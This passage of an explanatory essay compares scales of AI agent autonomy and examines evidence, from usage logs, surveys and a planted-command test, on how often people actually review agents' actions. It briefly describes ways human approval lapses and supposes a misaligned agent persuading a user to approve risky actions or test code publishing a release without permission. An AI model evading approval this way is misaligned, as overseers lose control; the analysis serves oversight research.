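The larger gap is that the Act covers manufacturers who overstate what their systems can do, but not those who understate it. As with the SAE levels, the same car could be classed as self-driving or driver-supervised depending on what its manufacturer told customers, and customers told to keep watching would be liable for whatever the software did. A company that wanted to avoid responsibility would therefore have a strong incentive to keep calling an excellent system "supervised". Verdicts like the one in *Benavides* weaken that incentive, because they can make the manufacturer pay damages even when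 it has told the driver to supervise.

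## How do the new scales for AI agents define full autonomy?

Driving is one task with a standard definition, so SAE International could define full automation as doing all of it wherever a typical driver could. An AI agent has no fixed task and might book a flight, then repair a database, so researchers who write scales for agents have had to rank something else. Because they have chosen different things, an agent at the top of one scale can be near the bottom of another.

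An engineer at a software company describes a fault or a new feature to a hypothetical coding agent. The agent plans the work, edits the code and runs tests without asking anyone. Once the tests pass, it asks the engineer for permission to release the new version to customers and waits for the answer.

### Who plays which part

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To illustrate the levels, they imagine asking the same agent, at each level, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

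| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the planning and the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable |
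| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources and data, and asks only for things like passwords and approval of important actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ partly in the kind of question the agent asks. At level 3 it might ask what the user needs from a report, whereas at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. At level 5, which is full autonomy, the agent asks nothing and the user's only control is an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as agents in sealed test environments and work so complex that a user's changes would make the result worse.

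The "user" can be a person or another AI system. If a chatbot sends a question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. An agent could therefore be at level 1, with its user planning everything, even though no human is involved. That agent might be highly autonomous in the ordinary sense, which concerns human involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, avoids this problem by applying the five levels to an agent's human user, and it requires stricter governance as the level rises.

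An older scale, from *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), ranks the AI's role. It is part of a framework for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Level 0 is working without AI.

| Level | AI's role | Example | Risks introduced |
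|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Checking grammar | Deskilling, disruption of established industries |
| 2 | Consultant | Summarising a set of documents | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3 | Collaborator | Training a chess player | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4 | Expert | Advancing scientific discovery | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui, a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
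| 5 | Agent | Acting as an autonomous personal assistant | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Deskilling appears as a risk at level 1, the lowest level that involves any AI, and presumably remains one at higher levels. The scale defines level 1 as leaving the human in full control of the task, so a person can have full control on this scale while losing the skill to do the work.

Another level 1 example is using a translation app to read the signs on doors. A traveller who doesn't know the language can't tell whether the translation is wrong, so the app's output determines which door they choose. The app effectively has autonomy over that choice, although the scale classes it as a tool.

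### What the software can do

Other scales rank the software rather than the relationship. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank how far an AI model controls the program around it. Their five levels, from lowest to highest, are:

- **Simple processor:** the model produces an output and the program prints it.
- **Router:** the model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
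- **Tool call:** the model chooses which function to run and what information to give it.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model also decides what to do next and whether to continue.
- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and the program runs it.

Anyone with the source code can check most of this. Mitchell and colleagues care about the last step because an agent that writes its own code could cause security breaches that its developers never foresaw. At the first four levels, developers control the code available to the agent, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders.

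The paper's definition of full autonomy isn't quite consistent. Its table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code, while the main text adds "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that writes and runs new code but needs its company's permission to release anything would be at the top level of the table. Yet the main text describes systems that retain some human control as "semi-autonomous".

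How well that rule works depends on how the company enforces it. If the agent runs its tests on a machine that holds the password to the release server, a few lines of test code could publish the new version without anyone's permission. Keeping the password where the agent can't reach it makes the rule much harder to get around, whatever code the agent writes.

A model's control of the program is also a poor measure of how much its choices matter. According to the table, a chatbot that writes and runs one line of code to calculate an average is a fully autonomous agent. A bank's program that uses a model to send each loan application down an "approve" or "reject" path is only a router, even though the model decides who gets a loan.

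Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, measure autonomy separately from impact, using a scale from A.0 to A.5 adapted from the SAE levels. At A.2, a system can do a range of tasks while its principal, the person or group it works for, stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks but relies on the principal for "critical determinations". At A.4, it does everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it does everything without oversight or control. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is aligned, limited in its capabilities and unable to affect anything outside a contained environment.

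They add three further dimensions: efficacy, which combines how much a system can change with how consequential its environment is; the complexity of its goals; and its generality. Their profiles of four systems show how these can diverge:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
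| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, though AlphaGo could affect only a game. The efficacy scores also cover systems that act only through people. A system with comprehensive influence through people scores 4, the same as one with intermediate influence that acts directly on the physical world. A navigation app that directed all of a city's drivers could therefore score highly for efficacy, but the SAE levels would not cover it.

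AlphaGo's autonomy score is harder to justify. It chose every move without human help, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it only a 3 because people had to start and end the games, handle technical problems and follow tournament rules. The score depends on which task is being rated, since AlphaGo was fully autonomous at choosing moves but not at running a tournament match. The Sheridan–Verplank scale has the same problem when people apply it to a whole system without saying which step they are rating.

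*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) equates autonomy with capability. It groups tasks by complexity and calculates the share SR(*k*) that an agent completes at each complexity *k*. The agent's autonomy level is the highest *k* at which SR(*k*) exceeds a chosen threshold *H*. If the coding agent completes 95% of tasks at complexity 1, 85% at complexity 2 and 60% at complexity 3, its level is 2 when *H* is 80% and 3 when *H* is 50%. Requiring the agent to ask permission before a release would not change its level.

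*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines control and ability in one six-level scale for agents that manage and analyse data. The agent takes charge of the task at level 3, human supervision ends at level 4, and the agent invents new methods at level 5. The first two of these steps concern control, but the last concerns ability, which is a separate matter because a highly capable system could invent methods under close supervision and a mediocre one could run unsupervised for years.

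### Knowing when to ask

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the driving levels but emphasizes handing back control. A level 2 agent works alone on well-defined parts of a task. A level 3 agent can also decide when a human should take over, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A level 4 agent has continuous autonomy that a human can override, and a level 5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions.

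*Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied Mirsky's scale to agents that sent emails, managed files and ran commands on a computer by themselves. It placed them at level 2, because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. The scale ranks an agent that carries on in such cases below one that stops to ask, even though the first might seem more autonomous in everyday language.

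This can move an agent's ratings on two scales in opposite directions. If developers improve the coding agent so that it notices ambiguous requests and asks the engineer what customers need, it rises from level 2 to level 3 on Mirsky's scale, because it now recognises the limits of its judgement. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the same agent falls from level 4 to level 3, because the engineer now contributes expertise as well as approval. Both changes in rating are accurate, since the agent has become more capable and also leaves more to the human.

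Definitions of full autonomy differ on whether the agent can turn to people for help. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 5 agent has no way to receive help from its user. For Morris and colleagues, a fully autonomous AI works without continuous oversight but consults people when necessary. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fully autonomous" medical agent that would check the quality of a scan, make a diagnosis, write the report and schedule a follow-up, but refer exceptions to humans. A hospital that ordered a fully autonomous system could therefore find that it and the supplier disagreed about whether the system would ever contact a doctor.

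### Capability and permission

In human organisations, someone may be able to do a job but need a manager's approval first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, using one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it is allowed to do.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
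| 1 | Recognises patterns and gives results when called | Does a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes defined tasks | Acts under supervision, with approval or safeguards such as a way to undo mistakes |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action |
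| 5 | Runs whole operations, monitors them and adapts | Makes its own decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

An agent's capability level sets the highest permission the company will consider, and the company lowers it if the risk is too great. One ExxonMobil system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, has capability C4 but permission A3, because a faulty repair could corrupt other data. At A5, which is full autonomy, people still have some influence, but only in advance, by writing the policies.

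Treating capability as an upper limit on autonomy is sensible, but organisations can ignore that limit and give a system far more authority than its abilities justify. For example, a bank might let a simple fraud-detection model block payments without anyone's approval. The model only recognises patterns, so the framework would limit it to A1, where a person calls it for each task.

Zheng and colleagues include reversibility in their permission levels, while *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action. Separating reversibility from permission seems right, because if a company starts making backups, an agent's deletions become reversible but the rule about who approves them stays the same.

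### One agent on every scale

The table below places the coding agent on each of the main scales. It also includes *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which ranks systems by how far they act on their own initiative.

| Scale | What it ranks | The coding agent's place | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4 of 5 | The engineer only approves releases |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Level 4 of 5 | The agent leads the work |
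| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | The highest level | The agent writes and runs new code |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks done without the principal | A.3 of A.5 | A person makes the critical decision |
| Mirsky | Independent decisions, including when to hand back control | Level 2 of 5 | A fixed rule tells the agent when to ask |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | What the agent can do | C4 of C5 | The agent plans open-ended work |
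| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What the agent may do | A3 of A5 | Edits are reversible and releases need approval |
| *The Autonomous Agency Scale* | Self-initiated behaviour | Level 1, "Responsive" | The agent starts only when the engineer asks |

Some of these ratings are debatable. At Morris and colleagues' level 2, the AI takes on a substantive role only when a human invokes it, and the coding agent also fits that description. Level 4 fits better because the agent leads once the work has begun. Feng and colleagues themselves put GitHub's coding agent at level 3 and another, Devin, at level 4, based on how both worked in June 2025.

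Much of the disagreement between the scales comes from giving a whole job a single rank. The Sheridan–Verplank scale rates each step separately, so it would put the agent's releases at level 5 and its edits at level 7 or above, since the agent makes edits without asking. Mitchell and colleagues rate the agent by its least restricted activity, writing code, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 reflects its most restricted one, the release.

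Another reason for Mirsky's low rating is that the agent asks at the right moment because its developers anticipated that moment. It might not ask at any other time.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* bases its lowest rating on who starts the work. But an engineer might start a project with a one-sentence request on Monday and receive a finished product for approval on Friday, after the agent has made nearly all the choices in between.

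Whether fully autonomous agents exist depends on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, cites a 2025 work for the view that none are yet in operation. Feng and colleagues had already listed two examples, Voyager, which explores the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, any agent that runs its own code is fully autonomous. These sources mostly disagree about what "fully autonomous" means, so a law against such agents would have to define the term.

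### Can developers choose the level?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from an agent's capability. In their example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's involvement changes. The company could block its coding agent's edit command until the engineer confirms each edit. Conversely, a weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job.

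ExxonMobil restricts its engineering adviser, an AI agent, to less than it is capable of doing. The agent helps engineers review roughly 20,000 field reports a year. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at C3, but the company permits it only to give advice because badly sized equipment can be impossible to correct once it is down a well.

Lowering an agent's autonomy is therefore possible, but its capability still affects how well each level works. A level 3 agent has to recognise when the user's advice would help, and a level 4 agent which actions are important enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list both as open problems. A rule such as "ask before a release" is easy to enforce, but "ask before doing anything risky" depends on the agent's judgement of risk. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that their levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI can tell when to ask for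 help. Autonomy is also less independent of capability in the test that Feng and colleagues propose, because the test bases an agent's level on the least help it needs to succeed.

An agent's capability also affects how much control human approval provides. Suppose the coding agent at first changes 50 lines of code for each release, and the engineer reads them all. After an upgrade, it changes 5,000, and the engineer relies on the agent's summary and test results. The company has made no new decision about autonomy, and the agent is still at level 4, but the engineer's judgement now has much less influence on what customers receive.

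Feng and colleagues concede part of this. They compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that cannot. If the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from the user to earn money, they write, "the risks of both agents are similar", even though a safety framework might rate the level 4 agent as safer.

How similar depends on how many bad proposals the user rejects. Let *e* be the share of proposed releases that contain a serious fault, and *r* the share of those that the engineer rejects. Without approval, a share *e* of the proposals reaches customers with a fault. With approval, the share is *e*(1 − *r*), so the approval prevents *e* × *r*. Here are some illustrative numbers for 1,000 proposed releases:

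| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 50 | 10 |
| Share the engineer rejects | 60% | 10% |
| Faulty releases without approval | 50 | 10 |
| Faulty releases with approval | 20 | 9 |
| Faulty releases that approval prevents | 30 | 1 |

Customers are better off after the upgrade because the agent makes fewer mistakes. But its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and the engineer makes almost no difference. The agent is at level 4 in both columns, and removing the approval would put it at level 5 in both. Customers would then get 30 more faulty releases before the upgrade, but only one more after it.

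Approval can still be useful. The engineer may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a large customer can't tolerate an interruption that day, and preventing even one fault might avert a catastrophe. Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent, whose objectives conflict with its user's, might persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, so the worst proposals could be the hardest to reject. In either case, a company that reserved its strictest checks for level 5 would overlook a level 4 agent whose user approved everything.

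### Where a tool would end

Only some of these scales say where a tool stops being a tool:

| Scale | Where a tool ends |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | After level 1, when the AI takes on a substantive role |
| Zheng and colleagues | After C1, when a system can reason well enough to advise; the permission scale has no such point |
| Feng and colleagues | No point named; all five levels describe agents |
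| Mitchell and colleagues | No point named; greater autonomy makes an agent more like a worker than a tool |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | No point named; a system with no goal, or no influence on its environment, is not an agent |
| Mirsky | No level named; the paper contrasts a "passive tool" with an agent that can refuse an instruction |

*From Prompts to Context* (2026) gives a more explicit criterion. It divides AI into tools, partners and autonomous agents, and defines a tool as AI that follows tightly specified instructions without substantially shaping the task. The coding agent would be an autonomous agent on this scale, because the engineer supplies a goal and the agent organises the work.

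The scales that name a point where a system stops being a tool place it early. A system can reach that point by influencing what people decide, long before it acts without approval. Karnofsky instead drew the line at carrying out the action. By his definition, ExxonMobil's adviser would be a tool because engineers carry out everything it recommends, but Zheng and colleagues would not class it as one, since it is a "junior operator" on their capability scale.

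There is good reason to draw the line early, because bad advice can do harm through the person who follows it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect a human reviewer to be able to catch a flawed recommendation. They also say nobody can check the adviser's outputs against an independent source of truth. The review therefore depends on the engineers' own expertise, which neither scale measures.

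A line drawn early on the scale is also hard to apply, because people can disagree about what counts as "substantive" or "substantially". Morris and colleagues put translating a sign at level 1 and summarising documents at level 2, but a reader can check a summary against the documents, while a traveller may have no way to check the translation.

Still, Morris and colleagues' scale best reflects the change in advanced chess. The program would have been a tool at level 1 in the late 1990s, but by 2007 it would have been close to level 4, at which the AI leads and the human gives guidance or does smaller tasks. On the permission scale, it would be at A2 in both periods because it only ever advised, and on Mirsky's it would be at level 1 because it only supported a person's moves. The program's level changes on Morris and colleagues' scale because that scale ranks who leads the work. But an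 inspector would have to find out who was leading before assigning a level, and their definitions include no method for doing so.

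## Can an AI agent's level be measured in use?

An inspector can start checking an agent's stated level by reading its documentation. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five user roles, from operator to observer, to 30 widely used agents. They relied on public material such as product documents and demos, and ran no experiments.

Most of the agents covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ran from level 2 to level 4, and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, from 4 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a business was setting them up, but at level 5 once a change in a database could start them automatically. A single label per product would hide these differences, which matters if a company sets its controls by level, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* recommends. Documents also describe what a product allows,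 which may be quite different from how people use it.

### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation, in which an agent works through a set of tasks with a user available to help. In the first round, the user gives no help. If the agent reaches a success threshold *T* on every main task, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the evaluators repeat the tasks and let the user do more each time, first approving or rejecting actions, as at level 4, and then giving advice, as at level 3. The user logs the help they give, and once the agent passes, the evaluators use the log to determine its level.

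Suppose evaluators test two coding agents and set *T* at 80%. The table gives each agent's lowest score on any task, with invented numbers.

| Help allowed | Level if the agent passes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 62% | 86% |
| Approvals and passwords | 4 | 74% | Not needed |
| Advice and preferences | 3 | 83% | Not needed |

Agent A is at level 3 and agent B at level 5. These results depend on the threshold *T*. Setting it at 70% would move A up to level 4, and setting it at 90% would move B below level 5. The test can also take a lot of work, since placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect and adjusting as needed.

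A more serious problem is that the test measures how well each agent works alone, which is capability, and Feng and colleagues wanted to keep capability separate from autonomy. Suppose B's developer makes it ask permission before every edit, while A's developer lets it publish code without asking anyone. The test would still put B two levels above A, although B leaves much more to its user.

Feng and colleagues conflate the user involvement an agent requests with the involvement it needs. They write that an evaluation should measure what the agent requests, but their procedure finds the least involvement it needs. The two differ when an agent needs advice but doesn't request it, or requests permission it doesn't need.

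Evaluators could fix the test by running each agent as its developer ships it, with its usual permission settings. They would count its requests and leave some unanswered to see whether it waits. B would stop at its first edit, while A would carry on and so count as fully autonomous however badly it performed. The original test would still be worth running alongside this one, because a company should worry about an agent that needs advice to succeed but never stops to get it.

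### Certificates

Feng and colleagues also suggest using such tests to issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. To get one, a developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

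Other developers could then look up how an agent behaves before connecting their own agents to it. A group of only level 1 agents, for instance, would make no progress because all of them would be waiting for instructions.

The weak point of certifying an agent's level is that users often control the settings that determine it. Switching off an agent's permission requests removes the approval that level 4 depends on, even though the agent's model, prompts, tools and environment stay the same. An issuer could refuse level 4 certificates to agents whose permission requests users can switch off. Or it could certify every agent at its least restrictive setting, which would put an agent with a "never ask" option at level 5 even if few users chose it.

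As with driving systems, no number of tests can prove that an agent will never act above a given level of autonomy. An inspector would have much stronger evidence if the code showed that the surrounding software blocks the action until someone approves it.

### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for making agents. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes without running the agents, which saves money and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage during the test. The last column below shows how well the researchers agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

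| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Agents interact with no set end | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
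| Observability | The user sees dashboards or explanations | No logs | 0.47 |

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64. Their agreement was surprisingly low for actions, which might seem the easiest to read from code. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the raters could not always tell what an application could do.

The raters judged human involvement mainly by one setting, which tells an agent to ask for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. After discussion, they put seven of the ten applications in the highest category.

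Even this setting can mislead. An agent set to "always" asks after each step, but if its developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. That moves it from level 5 to level 6 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, so an inspector would have to check both settings to determine its level.

Applications with several agents are even harder to rate. In two of the ten, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent consulted a person, but the agents that did the work did not. The raters gave GraphRAG the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement and Dream Team the highest. This difference may be justified, because a person can be the main source of input or only a fallback, but a single rating doesn't show which.

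Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. They also say that their method can't assess the needs and competence of the people who will use an agent. Reading the code can show that a program will ask for approval, but not whether users read the request before approving it.

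### What usage records show

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, uses two sets of records from the company's own products. One contains 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's Claude models. The other comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and some analyses use about 500,000 of its sessions.

The study measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Time is a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model doing the same work would appear less autonomous.

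The figures on approval are more useful. By default at the time, Claude Code asked before each action, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, or stretches of work, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

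Anthropic also saw less human involvement in harder work. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions by customers' agents, but in only 67% of actions in highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Two readings of automatic approval

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking each step. But many of them may have stopped reviewing the agent's work.

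The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for the first reading than it looks. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once the prompts are off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Some interruptions may therefore replace refusals rather than add to them. Experienced users may also set longer tasks. If a turn lasts twice as long and the chance of an interruption in any given minute stays the same, a rate of 5% per turn rises to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, without any closer supervision. Both figures are also averages over many users, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically.

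The records also can't show whether the user was watching during the other 91% of turns, when there was no interruption.

Independent records suggest that a lot of checking happens after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but they objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting that it didn't work. The rate was similar in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code.

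These developers were looking at results, but they may have noticed mainly what failed to work. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines that developers accepted, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all of it. Checking at the end is also too late if the agent has already deleted a database or sent someone a password.

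*SWE-chat* also casts doubt on how much the agent's own questions add to supervision. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of the developers they surveyed said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52% said they checked the result afterwards. But only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

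Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did.

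If experienced users were replacing one kind of supervision with another, those who gave agents more autonomy should have used more safeguards elsewhere. Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no sign of it. People who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and were no more likely to restrict the agent's access or use other protections. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but the lack of added safeguards counts against the more reassuring interpretation.

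The same survey shows why it is hard to assign a level to a product. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and planning, explained only about 2%. Wu and colleagues first planned to ask about the five user roles, but people who tried out the survey found the roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the final version used a plain five-point scale.

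### A planted command

The best evidence on whether people review actions comes from a test with a known right answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

The company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

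The testers were working on a practice project where mistakes had no consequences, and people may be more careful with their own files. That is less likely to explain the fall during the session, because the testers worked on the practice project throughout. Another possible explanation for the fall is that testers who clicked through quickly reached more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it was using to justify replacing human approval of each action with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% through.

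Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submits for approval. This suggests that both readings are partly right. Many people have largely stopped reviewing individual actions, though they still review the plan and the result. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but it offers little protection against a harmful action that is not in the plan and leaves no trace in the result.

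Watching agents between check-ins is also becoming more difficult. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. An interruption works only if the person notices the problem in time, and, as with veto periods, that is harder when one person has more actions to watch.

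### Evidence that approval has lapsed

An agent labelled as requiring human approval can effectively run without it, either because its requests never reach a person or because the person approves them regardless of their content.

Records can reveal the first if they show whether a person, a rule the user saved earlier or another program authorised each important action. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

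A program may also approve an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second AI agent reviews Codex's riskier requests. In its example, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would normally need a person's approval. The reviewing agent allows 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to do four of those seven, and the other three reach the user. A company could truthfully say that such an agent needs approval for risky actions, although a person almost never gives it.

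Many users keep no records that would show an agent's level in use. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Without records, an inspector could still use the unanswered-request test.

People are rubber-stamping requests when they refuse bad ones hardly more often than good ones. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts, and the testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of dangerous ones. The gap is small, but the comparison is rough because the two groups were different people in different settings.

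Both kinds of lapse reduce the protection that approval gives. If a share *a* of bad actions reaches a person, who refuses a share *r* of them, approval stops *a* × *r* of all bad actions. Suppose a company labels its coding agent level 4 because an engineer approves releases. According to its records, only 40% of releases reach the engineer, because a saved rule lets the rest through. The engineer refuses one in ten planted faults. If faulty releases are as likely as others to reach the engineer, approval stops only 4% of them, so the agent is running almost as if it needed no approval.

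That would not prove that nobody was in control, since the engineer might be watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. To find out, the inspector could plant harmless imitations of bad actions in sessions with no prompts, and record how often the engineer interrupts before they are complete. A count of ordinary interruptions can't show this, because it leaves out every bad action that nobody stopped. An engineer who caught most of the planted actions would be supervising the agent, but in a role between approver and observer that the five levels don't describe well.

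## What do levels miss when human understanding declines?

The division of work that a level describes can stay the same while the person gradually loses the ability to do their part. For example, an engineer might reject six in ten planted faults one year and only one in ten the next, with the same agent, settings and job.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how human understanding declines in process plants such as chemical works, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated whatever they could, which usually left people to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that both jobs need the practice that automation takes away.

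An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An experienced operator who only monitors the plant for a long time becomes inexperienced again, and may not be able to tell whether a problem comes from the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They also usually have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant.

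Even highly motivated people can't monitor a screen for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Bainbridge also doubted that an operator could judge the computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator should compare the result with. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is a fair description when checking an answer is as hard as finding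 one. It is too strong as a general rule, because checking is often much easier.

Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. If two plants run at the same level of automation, but one needs its operators to step in every week and the other every five years, the operators at the less reliable plant will be much better prepared.

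### Three kinds of loss

Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it covers three problems that are easy to confuse.

| What the person lacks | How quickly it can happen | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the current situation | Within minutes | Time to catch up |
| A skill they used to have | Over months or years | Practice |
| A skill they never learned | From their first day | Training from the beginning |

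Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer doesn't get that time, however skilled they are. Skills also decline when people don't use them. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

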